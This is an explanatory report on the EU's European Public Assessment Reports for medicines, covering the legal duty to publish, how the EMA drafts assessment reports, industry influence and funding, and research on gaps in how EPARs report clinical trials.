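# European Public Assessment Reports: how the EU drug regulator explains its approvals, how well it does so, and what the model would mean for frontier AI

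## What an EPAR is and the law that requires it

A European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) is the set of documents that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes about each medicine authorised through the European Union's central procedure. The EMA is the EU body that evaluates medicines and monitors them once they are on sale. The main document is the assessment report, in which the agency's scientific committee lays out the evidence on the medicine and its reasons for recommending approval. The set also includes a plain-language summary, the official instructions for prescribers and patients, and some shorter records. EU law requires the agency to publish the report and the summary even if no one asks for them.

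This makes the EPAR a possible template for other technologies that governments might one day approve before release, including frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its value as a template depends on what the law requires the regulator to publish, who writes the documents and how far the law controls their quality.

### How a medicine reaches the whole EU market

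A company can sell a medicine in Europe under national authorisations or under a single EU authorisation valid in every member state. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the centralised procedure, through which a company obtains the EU authorisation with one application. The procedure is compulsory for the medicines in the regulation's annex, which include biotechnology products and new substances for treating cancer, HIV and diabetes. Other medicines may use it if their active substance had no EU authorisation on 20 May 2004, if they are a significant innovation, or if an EU-wide authorisation would serve patients. Many older medicines and generics have only national authorisations and so have no EPAR.

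The company applies to the EMA with a dossier on how it makes the medicine, what laboratory and animal studies found, and how the medicine performed in trials on people. The company runs or pays for those studies and is responsible for the accuracy of what it submits. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), to which each member state appoints a member, examines the dossier. Two of its members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead the work with assessors from their national agencies. The committee can demand more data, ask an official laboratory to test the product, and send inspectors to the factory unannounced. It has 210 days to reach an opinion, or 150 for medicines of major public health interest on an accelerated track. The clock stops whenever the company is preparing answers, so the review takes longer in calendar time.

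Under Regulation 726/2004, the EU must refuse authorisation if the company "has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated" the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, so the burden of proof lies with the company. A new medicine does not have to work better than those already on sale, and the regulation leaves prices and reimbursement to the member states. National bodies deciding whether to pay for a medicine, and doctors choosing between two, may therefore have questions that the committee did not have to answer in its assessment.

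The committee only advises. After its opinion, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days to argue its case, and the committee then takes up to 60 days to reconsider. The EMA sends the final opinion to the European Commission (the EU's executive), the member states and the company, together with a report that describes the assessment and explains its conclusions. The Commission drafts a decision within 15 days, the member states have 22 days to comment, and the Commission then adopts the final decision. If the Commission's draft departs from the agency's opinion, which is rare, it must attach a detailed explanation. The assessment report is therefore first a working document for the officials who decide, and the public gets it afterwards.

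The Commission can approve some medicines on less evidence than usual. A conditional marketing authorisation covers medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases that existing treatments do not serve well. The Commission can grant it before comprehensive clinical data exist if the benefit of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk of deciding early. The authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the company must complete or start studies to confirm that the medicine's benefits exceed its risks. Authorisation under exceptional circumstances is for medicines for which the company can show that it cannot provide comprehensive data, for instance because the disease is extremely rare. The agency reassesses the conditions of this authorisation every year.

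### Some vocabulary for reading about trials

In a randomised controlled trial, investigators assign patients by chance to the new medicine or to a comparator, which may be an established treatment or a placebo (an inactive look-alike). Chance assignment makes the groups similar in everything except the treatment, so a large enough difference in outcomes is evidence that the medicine caused it. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who is receiving which treatment. A single-arm trial gives the new medicine to everyone and has no comparison group, so readers have to estimate from other sources how the patients would have fared without it.

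Before a trial starts, the investigators write a plan called the protocol. It specifies a primary endpoint, which is the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds or fails, such as death within a year. Secondary endpoints are the other outcomes listed in the protocol. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as longer life. Companies usually test a medicine first on small groups to find a safe dose (phase 1), then on somewhat larger groups to look for early signs of an effect (phase 2), and then on hundreds or thousands of patients to confirm the effect (phase 3). Pivotal trials are the ones on which the approval decision mainly rests. For each trial, the company writes a clinical study report, often hundreds or thousands of pages long. An indication is the use that the regulator approves, defined by a disease,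 a group of patients and sometimes a stage of treatment.

The same trial result can look larger or smaller depending on how a report states it. Suppose that 100 of 500 patients on placebo have a stroke, compared with 75 of 500 on the new medicine. The risk falls from 20% to 15%, which is an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points and a relative reduction of 25%. Doctors would have to treat 20 patients to prevent one stroke. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction runs from about 0.3 to 9.7 points. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit close to zero and with one almost twice the estimate. Any unwelcome medical occurrence during the trial is called an adverse event, and it is also called an adverse reaction if someone suspects that the medicine caused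 it.

### What the set contains

EMA's publication schedule, *What we publish on medicines and when*, lists five components of a new EPAR. The agency records the procedural history in a further document, which it updates as the authorisation changes.

| Document | What it is for | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine overview | Explains to the public what the medicine treats, how patients use it and why the EU approved it | EMA staff |
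| Product information | Gives prescribers the summary of product characteristics (indications, doses, warnings) and patients the package leaflet | The company drafts it; the CHMP requires changes and endorses the final text |
| List of authorised presentations | Identifies each approved strength, form and pack size | EMA staff, from the terms of the authorisation |
| Assessment report | Sets out the evidence and the reasons for the opinion | The CHMP, working from the rapporteurs' assessments, with EMA staff |
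| Risk management plan | Describes known and possible risks, gaps in knowledge, and the measures and studies planned in response | The company; the agency's committees review it |
| Procedural steps | Logs changes to the authorisation after approval | EMA staff |

The company writes the first draft of the documents that govern how people use the medicine and how the company will manage its risks, while the regulator writes the documents that justify the decision. The product information gives the approved conclusions without the argument for them, so anyone who wants to know why the committee believed a trial has to read the assessment report.

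The EMA continues to update an EPAR after the medicine is approved. When a company wins approval for a new indication, the agency publishes a further assessment report on that change and revises the other documents. For most other changes to an authorisation, which EU law calls variations, it updates the product information and adds a public assessment report only if the change is particularly important. If the authorisation lapses or the company gives it up, the agency keeps the documents online with a watermark. The page for a medicine approved ten years ago may therefore contain a current leaflet and an original assessment report that describes only the evidence available at the time.

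### Article 13(3), phrase by phrase

One short paragraph of the regulation sets out the duty to publish. EMA's own definition, *European public assessment report*, cites that paragraph as the basis for both the report and the public overview. The paragraph uses the name EPAR without defining it, and the summary is the only component it expressly includes. Much of the rest of the EPAR is there because of other provisions or the agency's practice. Article 10(6), for example, separately requires the agency to disseminate the product information and the conditions of the authorisation.

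Article 13(3) first requires the agency to "immediately publish" the committee's assessment report. The regulator must publish a document it wrote itself, so a company cannot meet the obligation by issuing its own account of its product. The paragraph does not specify the event from which "immediately" runs. But it refers to an opinion in favour of authorisation and appears beside the rules on the authorisation's entry into force across the EU, so the natural reading is that the duty arises when the Commission grants the authorisation. The agency's schedule follows that reading and allows two weeks from the Commission's decision.

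Along with the report, the agency must publish "the reasons for its opinion in favour of granting authorisation". This phrase covers the reasons that support approval and does not separately require an account of the objections that the committee considered and set aside. A good assessment report will include those objections anyway, since a reader can hardly judge the reasons for approval without them, but the obligation to include them has to come from professional standards or the agency's templates.

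The agency publishes the report "after deletion of any information of a commercially confidential nature". Article 13(3) makes this deletion compulsory, with no exception for confidential facts that doctors or patients would find useful. It does not define "commercially confidential", so what the public can read depends heavily on how the agency interprets the term when a company asks it to remove a passage.

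The last requirement is a summary "written in a manner that is understandable to the public". This standard is ambitious because it depends on whether readers understand the summary, but the law provides no way to check that. It sets no reading level or maximum length and doesn't require testing with readers. The only section it requires in the summary is one on the conditions of use, so a summary could meet that requirement without giving any figure for how well the medicine works. The EMA has filled the gap with its own reflection paper and has changed the format over the years.

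Two neighbouring articles also require disclosure about medicines that do not reach the market. Article 12(3) requires public access to information about every refusal and the reasons for it. Under Article 11, if a company withdraws its application before the committee has given an opinion, the agency must publish the company's reasons and, "if available", the assessment report. The public may therefore learn little about an early withdrawal, because the committee may not yet have produced a report.

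Article 61, which governs the committee's membership and working methods, also covers disagreement among members. They must do their best to reach a scientific consensus. If they fail, the opinion consists of the majority's position together with the divergent positions and the grounds for them. Many expert bodies do not give a minority this right to have its reasons included in the official opinion. Article 13(3) does not mention dissent, but readers can find the divergent positions because the agency attaches them to the assessment report.

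### From documents on request to a duty to publish

The present regulation replaced Council Regulation (EEC) No 2309/93, which the member states adopted in July 1993. That law created both the centralised procedure and the agency, which opened in London in 1995 as the European Agency for the Evaluation of Medicinal Products, or EMEA. It gave interested persons access to the committee's assessment report and its reasons, minus confidential information, but only on request. The agency published the reports without waiting for requests. In 2004 the legislators made publication mandatory and added the summary for the public.

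Even the weaker version was a considerable step for the mid-1990s. National agencies in Europe generally announced which medicines they had approved and on what terms, but did not publish the assessments behind those decisions. In the United Kingdom, section 118 of the Medicines Act 1968 made it a criminal offence for officials to disclose information they had obtained under the act, except as part of their duties. Outsiders could learn that a medicine was on the market and how to take it, but had no official account of which trials had persuaded the regulator or what concerns it had. The EPAR gave them this account for every centrally approved medicine, in a broadly common format, so they could compare decisions.

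National agencies now have a similar duty for the medicines they authorise themselves. Article 21 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's general code on medicines for human use, requires them to publish an assessment report with their reasons and a summary the public can understand. They must also justify their decision separately for each indication.

### The reform of 2026

A new regulation will soon replace the 2004 one. The Commission proposed it on 26 April 2023, along with a directive to replace the general code. The European Parliament's *Authorisation and supervision of medicinal products for human use* (2024) records the first-reading vote of 10 April 2024, when members backed their own version by 488 votes to 67, with 34 abstentions. That version was a negotiating position and never became law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own negotiating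 position on 4 June 2025 and reached a deal with Parliament on 11 December 2025.

Formal adoption took most of another year. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 28 September 2026 and Parliament completed the procedure on 25 November. The new regulation also absorbs the separate laws on medicines for rare diseases and for children. The EU's Official Journal published the texts on 3 December. According to Europa Press's *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, they enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most provisions apply only from December 2028. The exceptions the article lists, which apply earlier, concern matters such as shortages, incentives for new antibiotics and regulatory test environments. Article 13(3) of the old regulation therefore remains the basis for new EPARs until December 2028.

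The reform changes how medicines are approved more than it changes the agency's duty to explain approvals. It cuts the time for scientific assessment from 210 days to 180, and the number of agency committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and the committee that monitors safety. In the wording that Parliament and Council agreed before the final votes, the duty to publish moves to Article 16(3) but keeps its central terms. The agency must still publish "immediately", give its reasons for favouring approval, and delete commercially confidential information. The summary would expressly have to summarise the assessment report, which ties it more closely to the scientific text.

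That agreed wording adds a requirement for the assessment report to justify the route used when the EU grants a conditional authorisation, an authorisation under exceptional circumstances or a new type of temporary emergency authorisation. This is probably the most useful change for readers, since these approvals rest on incomplete data. The EPAR must also include a summary of the studies on the medicine's environmental risks, the agency's assessment of them, and extra information on antimicrobials. Where there is substantial uncertainty about whether a surrogate endpoint predicts the health outcome that matters, the committee can recommend requiring the company to substantiate the clinical benefit after approval. Companies also can no longer withdraw an application once the committee has given its opinion, even if the opinion is negative and the refusal is not yet formal.

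### What the law leaves open

Both the 2004 paragraph and its agreed successor require an assessment report to describe the assessment and state reasons, but neither requires specific details such as the number of patients in each pivotal trial, the result on the primary endpoint or its confidence interval. A report could comply whether it gave a trial half a page or ten pages. How detailed and consistent the reports are depends on the agency's internal guidance and the assessors' habits.

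Regulation 726/2004 requires companies to keep informing the agency of both positive and negative results after approval, in all indications and populations, including uses that the authorisation does not cover. Its publication rule does not expressly require the committee to describe in the assessment report an unsuccessful trial it knows about, or to say how far the result weakened its confidence in the successful ones. For someone who relies on the report to understand the evidence as a whole, the omission of a failed trial could matter more than a missing detail about a trial that the report does cover.

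The regulation sets deadlines in days for the committee's opinion, the company's appeal, the Commission's draft and the member states' comments, but for publication it specifies only "immediately". The agency set the two-week target in its schedule itself and could lengthen it without a change in the law.

Enforcement is even weaker. The regulation's supervision provisions apply to companies, which can lose an authorisation if they break the rules. Article 13(3) sets no consequence for a late, thin or unclear EPAR, and it assigns no outside body to check the reports. A dissatisfied reader can write to the agency or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot force the agency to rewrite a report.

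## How the assessment report is drafted and adopted

National assessors, EMA staff and committee members revise the assessment report for about a year before the public sees the final version. The company reads some of the earlier drafts and answers the questions in them. The public usually doesn't see the drafts or the company's answers.

### Who does the writing

The rapporteur and co-rapporteur have national assessors evaluate the data rather than doing it themselves, as the independent French drug bulletin Prescrire (2009) pointed out. The assessors write separate reports on the medicine's quality (how the company makes and checks it), on the laboratory and animal studies, and on the clinical trials. They then condense these into an overview, which eventually becomes the assessment report in the EPAR. In parallel, two members of the agency's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk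 Assessment Committee (PRAC), assess the company's risk management plan.

EMA staff help write the assessment report that is issued in the committee's name. The agency sets up a product team for each application, headed by a product lead. According to EMA's *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026), this team advises the assessors and the company on procedure, helps produce the lists of questions, and prepares the committee's assessment report and the EPAR. Under the current template, EMA's *CHMP assessment report for initial marketing application* (2025), agency staff complete the administrative section alone, and the product lead co-authors all other sections with the rapporteurs.

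### The 210 days

The table follows a standard application, counting only the days when the clock is running.

| Day | What happens | Who writes | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–82 | First assessments arrive | Rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's teams | The assessments, for information only |
| 94 | Assessment of the risk management plan arrives | PRAC rapporteur's team | Nothing |
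| 100–112 | Members comment; peer reviewers discuss the draft questions | Committee members, rapporteurs, EMA staff | Nothing |
| 120 | CHMP adopts its list of questions; clock stops | CHMP | The list and the committee's overview |
| 121 | Clock restarts | Company submits its answers | – |
| 157 | Joint assessment of the answers arrives | Rapporteurs together | The assessment, for information only |
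| 180 | CHMP adopts a list of outstanding issues if needed; clock stops | CHMP | The list and an updated overview |
| 181–202 | Company answers; rapporteurs update the joint report | Company, then rapporteurs | A hearing, if one is needed |
| By 210 | CHMP adopts its opinion, the report and the product information | CHMP | The outcome |

The rapporteur and co-rapporteur work separately at first, so that the committee gets two readings of the same evidence. Each used to write a full overview, using EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* template (2021). According to EMA's *Assessment templates and guidance*, this changed in January 2025, when the agency and the assessors began managing the documents in a shared online workspace. The rapporteur now uploads an overview by day 80, and the co-rapporteur has until day 82 to paste assessments into 27 boxes in the same file and add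 questions. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* still describes the two assessments as independent. The two-day gap leaves the co-rapporteur little time to adjust a view after reading the rapporteur's, but both assessments are now in one document almost from the start.

Other CHMP members act as peer reviewers. They check whether the scientific arguments are sound and focus on points where the two teams differ. On day 112 they go through the draft objections with the rapporteurs and EMA staff. The company doesn't see their comments and is not meant to contact the reviewers. By day 120 the committee has merged the two assessments into one report and adopted its questions. It divides them into major objections, which prevent a favourable opinion until the company resolves them, and other concerns.

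The company then generally has up to three months to reply. It can meet the rapporteurs and EMA staff to ask about the reasons for a question and discuss how it plans to answer, although EMA warns that they will not assess the answers in advance. For most applications, the company also receives a list of outstanding issues at day 180 and has up to another month to respond.

If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its application before the committee in an oral explanation. The company can also request one, but it may only clarify the outstanding issues. EMA's guidance still describes these hearings as fully remote, but Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates* reports that the agency is piloting a return to face-to-face meetings because companies value them. The committee may also consult outside doctors, scientists and patients before it adopts an opinion,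 usually by consensus. In a re-examination, a different rapporteur and co-rapporteur consider the company's grounds for appeal using only the data the committee already had.

### From the adopted report to the public one

The agency's standard operating procedure for the next stage, *Preparation of an initial European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)* (Kieffer, 2012), was due for review in 2015. No later version appears to be public, but EMA still listed a procedure of this kind among its guidance in 2026.

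The day after a favourable opinion, EMA staff send the adopted report to the company. The company has 15 calendar days to identify what it considers commercially confidential and to propose deletions or alternative wording, with reasons. The product team leader checks these proposals with colleagues and may involve the agency's lawyers. Staff may change the report only to protect confidential information or to correct factual errors and grammatical mistakes. They consult the rapporteur only if a proposed deletion affects the report's scientific integrity, for example by changing a data table.

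About five weeks after the opinion, the CHMP's members receive a draft that marks each change and gives the reason for it. They have ten days to comment. If any member comments, staff prepare a second draft for the committee to adopt around day 60. The agency then removes the names of the assessors, the peer reviewers and its own team leader, along with all annexes except any divergent positions. A senior official approves the English text, and the company receives the final version before the public does.

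### "In agreement with the industry"

*EMA must improve the quality of its clinical trial reports* (Barbui, Baschirotto and Cipriani, BMJ, 2011) described the EPAR as "written in agreement with the industry". If that means the company must consent to the text, EMA's procedure contradicts it. The committee adopts its conclusions before the company receives the final report for comment, and agency staff decide which of the company's proposals to accept. An earlier version of the procedure was in force when the article appeared, but none of the 2012 changes Kieffer lists concerns the company's right to comment.

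The phrase has some basis, though. The procedure's flow chart includes a step called "Reach agreement on applicant/MAH's proposals" (MAH means marketing authorisation holder), but the instructions for that step describe an internal discussion, after which staff inform the company of the outcome. In the 2026 timetable, the agency finalises the EPAR by day 277 "in consultation with" the rapporteurs, the committee and the company. "Consultation" is the more accurate word, but a company can still affect the scientific text by pointing out factual errors. Correcting a fact may be hard to distinguish from softening a description, and outsiders cannot check how staff told them apart because the marked-up draft stays inside the agency.

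The company probably has more influence earlier, when its comments can still change the committee's mind. It supplies the data, reads the first assessments before the committee has settled its questions, and answers the objections. This is normal in a fair review, since assessors make mistakes and the company knows its trials best. But the final report describes a case that the company has had two or three chances to improve, while outside critics of the medicine have had far less access to the discussion.

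EMA has also tried having companies draft parts of the reports. EMA's *Revamp of marketing authorisation assessment templates* describes a pilot in which applicants filled in the factual parts of the day 80 reports before the assessors added their evaluations. The agency concluded in 2026 that this brought no overall benefit to either side. It recommended at least five more trials for the quality reports, of which the pilot had included only three, and suggested that companies complete only the tables in the non-clinical and clinical reports. The British regulator, MHRA, goes further and expects applicants to complete the factual sections of its *Clinical Assessment Report*, a template for national applications, "without any bias or promotional intent". This saves assessors from copying out data, but when they work from a company's description of its own trials, they can easily miss what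 the company left out.

### Who pays for the assessment

About nine-tenths of the EMA's budget comes from fees and charges that companies pay, and most of the rest comes from the EU. The agency passes part of this money on to the national authorities whose assessors evaluate the applications. Critics argue that regulators funded this way come to depend on a steady flow of applications and may start to treat companies as customers. Prescrire concluded from four years of requests for documents that the agency cared more about protecting companies' interests than about giving access to scientific knowledge. Its evidence shows that the agency was reluctant to disclose documents, but cannot establish that fees were the cause.

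The main safeguard against a company buying a result is that EU law governs the fees, and the agency charges for an application at the start, whether it ends in approval, refusal or withdrawal. Small and medium-sized companies can be exempt from the fee if they have taken the agency's scientific advice into account and their application still fails. This protects smaller companies, but it also means that the agency earns more from them when they succeed.

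Committee members and experts must also declare their financial interests every year. In 2009 Prescrire found only the CHMP members' declarations online and had to request those of other experts. The agency has since begun to publish those too. These rules address personal conflicts of interest and the reward for any single decision, but only more public money could remove the agency's general dependence on the industry it regulates.

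### What disappears on the way

EMA calls the shared file a "Master living document". Staff save a copy at each milestone before the authors revise the master, so the agency has a record of how the assessment developed. The published report normally gives the dates on which the committee adopted its questions, but not the questions themselves. Readers can still learn of a first-round objection if the authors discuss it in the final text.

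EMA asks assessors to write concisely, to concentrate on data that bear on the balance of benefits and risks or on the product information, and to leave out some of what the company submitted. Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025) write in *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment of oncology drug applications* that assessors should also stop describing an uncertainty in the benefit-risk section once they have resolved it. This keeps the section focused on unresolved problems, but a reader may not learn that a doubt once looked serious enough to block approval, or what resolved it.

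The public learns less about the assessors' separate views. The template asks for each rapporteur's own conclusion at day 80, but the EPAR presents the committee's conclusion at day 210. If the co-rapporteur first recommended refusal but no longer dissented at the vote, the EPAR need not mention the earlier recommendation. The public sees the company's answers only to the extent that the assessors restate them, and the agency does not routinely publish the detailed national reports behind the overview.

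EMA (2025) says that it may provide other non-confidential documents on request, but a request can yield very little. When Prescrire asked for a report by the Swedish agency, the rapporteur for the obesity drug rimonabant, 65 of the 68 pages it received were blacked out. The company seeking approval, by contrast, receives the rapporteurs' assessments during the review and may share the agency's assessment documents with regulators outside the EU.

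The public can learn more about the objections to a medicine if the company withdraws its application than if the medicine is approved. After a withdrawal, the agency publishes the latest intermediate version of the report that the committee adopted, which may set out major objections that the company had not yet answered. For an approved medicine, the final report replaces that version.

### One text or several

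The best reason for publishing a single consolidated text is that the committee, not an individual assessor, is responsible for the opinion. The first assessments are provisional, and EMA tells companies that they do not represent the CHMP's position. If EMA published them all, readers might give an early mistake the same weight as the final conclusion. Assessors might also write more cautiously if they expected critics or companies to hold them personally to their first impressions. A single text is also shorter and makes reports on different medicines easier to compare.

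This format leaves out how the argument developed. Readers cannot tell whether two teams reached the same conclusion separately or one persuaded the other, or whether a company overcame an objection with new analysis or with a narrower indication. Each of these is a different reason for confidence in an approval. The US Food and Drug Administration gives outsiders more of this history because it releases its reviewers' own documents.

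The case for a single text is much weaker for the lists of questions from days 120 and 180. The CHMP adopts those lists itself, so publishing them would not expose any individual's provisional opinion or divide responsibility for the decision. The agency could attach the major objections to the EPAR, with a sentence on how the company resolved each one. Staff would have more confidential material to check, but the agency already holds the lists and the assessments of the company's answers.

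## How the report describes the clinical trials

Because the agency does not publish its lists of questions or earlier drafts, readers of an EPAR depend on the final assessment report for information about the trials. To check the committee's reasoning, they need much of the information the committee had: how the investigators ran each trial, which patients took part, how large the effect was and how precisely the trial measured it, how many patients dropped out, and what harms occurred.

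Readers also need to know about failed trials. Under the usual statistical test, an ineffective medicine has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat placebo in any one trial. The chance of this happening in both of two trials is about 1 in 1,600, but the chance of it happening in at least two of five is about 1 in 170. Two successful trials are therefore weaker evidence if the company also ran three unsuccessful ones, and a reader who sees only the successes cannot take that into account.

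### Where the template puts each item

The current template, EMA's *CHMP assessment report* (2025), has a place for nearly everything on this list.

| What a reader needs | Section of the template | What assessors should provide |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the trials | 6.1.2, tabular overview | Design, control, duration, population, primary endpoint and patient numbers for "all relevant clinical trials submitted" |
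| Design and comparator | 6.3.2, study design | Randomisation, blinding, comparator, dose, number of groups and duration, with a diagram |
| Patients | 6.3.2, patient population and baseline data; 6.3.3, special populations | Main entry criteria, characteristics of each group, any imbalance between groups, and numbers of children, older people and people with kidney or liver disease |
| Primary endpoint | 6.3.2, objectives and estimands | The outcome, when investigators measured it, and how they treated patients who stopped or switched |
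| Effect size | 6.3.2, outcomes and estimation | The result with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, preferably in a table |
| Drop-outs | 6.3.2, participant flow | How many patients left the treatment or the study, and why |
| Changes of plan | 6.3.2, deviations from study plan | Amendments to the protocol or analysis plan, and important violations |
| Harms | 6.4, clinical safety | Numbers exposed, adverse events compared with the control groups, serious events, deaths, and patients who stopped because of an adverse event |
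| Failed trials | None of their own | An entry in the overview table if the assessors consider the trial relevant |

The "estimand" in the row on the primary endpoint is an exact statement of the effect that the investigators want to measure, including how they account for patients who stop the medicine or switch to another. Suppose 100 patients start a new medicine. Seventy stay on it, and 60 of them improve. The other 30 stop early and switch to another medicine, and 10 of them improve. If the investigators count every patient who improved, whether or not they stopped, the result is 70%. If they count stopping as a failure, it is 60%. If they estimate what would have happened had nobody stopped, and assume the 30 would have improved at the same rate as the others, it is 86%. All three are legitimate measures, but a reader who has only the percentage cannot tell how the investigators accounted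 for the patients who stopped.

EMA tells assessors to keep facts and opinions apart, which helps readers distinguish the data from the committee's interpretation. The rapporteur's team writes the factual description of each trial. The co-rapporteur's team checks that description instead of writing an independent one, and adds to it only if it disagrees or finds a major omission.

The safety section separates facts from opinions in the same way. Assessors are instructed to list the adverse events in the trials first, then list the ones the company proposes to name as adverse reactions in the product information and explain how the company chose them. They give their own view of that choice in the discussion. If they do this, a reader can trace how a long table of events became a shorter list of side effects.

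Assessors still have much discretion over which results to include. They should include secondary endpoints only if these are important and critical to interpreting the study, and may leave out those that closely track the primary endpoint. They describe subgroup analyses "if relevant and important". Some selection is necessary, but assessors could omit a disappointing secondary result without breaking a rule.

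Trials that contradict the company's case fit the template least well. The template has an optional section after the main studies for "supportive" ones, which EMA defines as additional experimental studies that support the indication. An assessor describing a small trial in which the medicine did not work has to put it among the main studies or mention it only in the overview table and the discussion.

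### The drug bulletins' reviews of 1998 and 2001

The earliest systematic criticism came from the International Society of Drug Bulletins (ISDB), a network of publications that inform doctors and pharmacists about medicines. In 1998 it examined nine EPARs from the agency's first years. According to *Verbraucherschutz bei der Arzneimittelzulassung in Europa* (2001), an article in the German member bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief, the reports confused even specialists. The reviewers often could not tell where the data came from, because references were missing or inadequate. Some sections were so detailed that they were hard to follow, while others lacked relevant information.

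The ISDB asked for a uniform format, and senior agency staff promised one in December 1998. When the ISDB repeated the exercise in November 2000, for a review it published in 2001, every EPAR had the same eight sections. But in some EPARs, the reviewers found two sections that contradicted each other. Some sections existed in several versions, and readers often could not tell which was valid.

In October 2004 Prescrire, a member of the network, listed the main conclusions of both reviews. The clinical section was often incomplete or lacking in detail, and the section on adverse reactions varied widely in quality between EPARs. The reports gave almost no information about the committee experts' questions or doubts, and did not mention dissent. They contained no data comparing the drugs with other treatments. Prescrire thought the situation had "barely improved" by 2004.

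These reviews covered few reports, and neither bulletin's account gives the number of EPARs with each fault, so they cannot serve as a baseline for measuring later progress. The reviewers were also advocates, since the ISDB had repeatedly called for the agency to be more open. Der Arzneimittelbrief suspected that the agency wanted to mislead readers, and pointed out that industry then paid 60% of the agency's running costs. But contradictory sections and uncertainty about versions suggest poor editing more than an intent to mislead.

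Prescrire acknowledged that its complaint about comparisons was partly about the law, which does not require a new medicine to be better than existing ones. The complaint about misgivings has held up better, because the agency still does not routinely publish the committee's lists of questions.

### The BMJ article of 2011 and the agency's reply

In May 2011, Barbui and two colleagues, mental health researchers at the University of Verona, found that EPARs documented the results of phase 3 trials "poorly and inconsistently". They argued that better reporting would make EPARs more useful to doctors, researchers and consumers. Other critics had asked the agency to publish more information, such as whether the committee had voted by majority and what other regulators had decided. Barbui and colleagues were surprised to find no criticism of the quality of the information already in the reports.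 The ISDB had criticised it 13 years earlier, although with less emphasis on phase 3 trials.

Only BMJ subscribers can read the detailed results, including which drugs and trials the researchers examined. Two later open-access studies, on medicines for rare diseases and for psychiatric conditions, give counts that anyone can check.

The agency replied on 1 June 2011 in a letter on the BMJ's website. It said that the transparency of its scientific discussions had been a priority since it opened in 1995, according to European Sources Online's *European Medicines Agency responds to criticism over clinical trial reporting* (2011). On 20 June, the journal published a letter from Andreas Pott, then the agency's acting executive director, as *EMA's response to articles* (Pott, 2011). The trade publication Scrip reported in *EMA's Pott welcomes panning of under par EPARs* that the agency welcomed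 the criticism.

The plural "articles" probably reflects a second dispute. Pink Sheet's *Researchers criticise EMA over trial reporting and access to "commercial" raw data* recounts that another BMJ article had shortly before accused regulators of putting drug companies' profits ahead of patients by restricting access to unpublished trial reports. The two complaints need different remedies, because an agency could release every company document on request and still omit confidence intervals from its assessment reports. The agency's long record of publishing assessments is relevant to its openness in general, but does not answer a complaint about what those assessments contain.

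### What researchers could not find in the reports

The most detailed published counts concern orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. *Clinical evidence for orphan medicinal products* (Picavet, Cassiman and colleagues, 2013) examined all 64 that had an EU authorisation as of 1 July 2012. The EPARs and the agency's related scientific discussions identified 117 studies as pivotal or main. The researchers excluded nine because the EPAR contained too little information to analyse them.

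Eight of the nine excluded studies consisted of reports from the medical literature and the other drew on patient registries, so none was a conventional trial. Their exclusion shows that when an approval rested partly on older published evidence, the EPAR could be too brief for an outsider to judge that evidence. For three uses of the medicines, literature reports were the only pivotal evidence.

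For the other 108 studies, Picavet and colleagues used a checklist that they had designed for orphan medicines.

| Item | Studies for which the EPAR reported it (of 108) |
|---|---|
| The treatment | 107 (99%) |
| Main endpoints | 101 (94%) |
| Criteria for selecting patients | 100 (93%) |
| Actual probability values | 73 (68%) |
| Description of the patients, such as age and sex | 70 (65%) |
| Reasons why patients were lost to follow-up | 70 (65%) |
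| Possible bias or confounding | 45 (42%) |
| Estimated effects for all primary and secondary endpoints | 39 (36%) |
| Variability for all primary and secondary endpoints | 15 (14%) |

The reports usually described what the investigators had set out to do, but were much weaker on what happened. For 34 studies, nearly a third, the EPAR gave no measure of variability, so readers cannot tell how precise the estimated benefit is.

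Investigators randomised patients in 70 of the studies, but the EPARs did not describe the method for 43 of those. The method matters because a doctor who can predict the next assignment can steer healthier patients towards the new medicine. For about four studies in ten, the researchers could not tell whether the participants resembled the patients who would take the medicine.

Some of the figures are low because the standard is strict. A trial may have a dozen secondary endpoints, and an assessor who follows the 2025 template would deliberately leave some out and so fall short on the last two rows of the table. The low figures for patient descriptions and the reasons patients dropped out are harder to excuse, because these are basic facts about a trial. Picavet and colleagues also noted that EPARs, unlike journal articles, have no space limit.

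The study has weaknesses. One researcher assessed all 64 medicines, and a second checked a random sample of 29. The checklist often combined "no" with "not reported", so a missing item might mean that the trial investigators never did something or that the EPAR didn't mention it. The researchers did not include other medicines for comparison or separate older EPARs from newer ones. Their results describe reports written before mid-2012, many on templates the agency has since replaced.

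Researchers had similar trouble with psychiatric medicines. In *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency*, Erhel, Scanff and Naudet (2020) used EPARs published between 1996 and 2016 to try to calculate how well each medicine worked. These covered 27 successful applications and 137 randomised trials. For 89 of the trials, about two-thirds, the EPAR lacked the data for a direct calculation. The paper's breakdown of the trials adds up to more than 137, so this proportion is approximate.

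The researchers used Cohen's *d*, which takes only two figures to calculate. It is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual patients' results vary. If patients on a new antidepressant improve by 2.5 points more than those on placebo and the standard deviation is 9 points, *d* is 0.28, which researchers conventionally call small. That is close to the median effect that Erhel and colleagues found against placebo. If an EPAR gives only the 2.5-point difference, readers cannot compare the result with other trials on a common scale.

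The researchers requested the company's study reports for all 89 trials. A year later, they had received 19. They filled some of the remaining gaps with data from their own earlier work and with estimates based on p-values and patient numbers, but they still could not calculate an effect size for 37 of the 136 trials in their final analysis.

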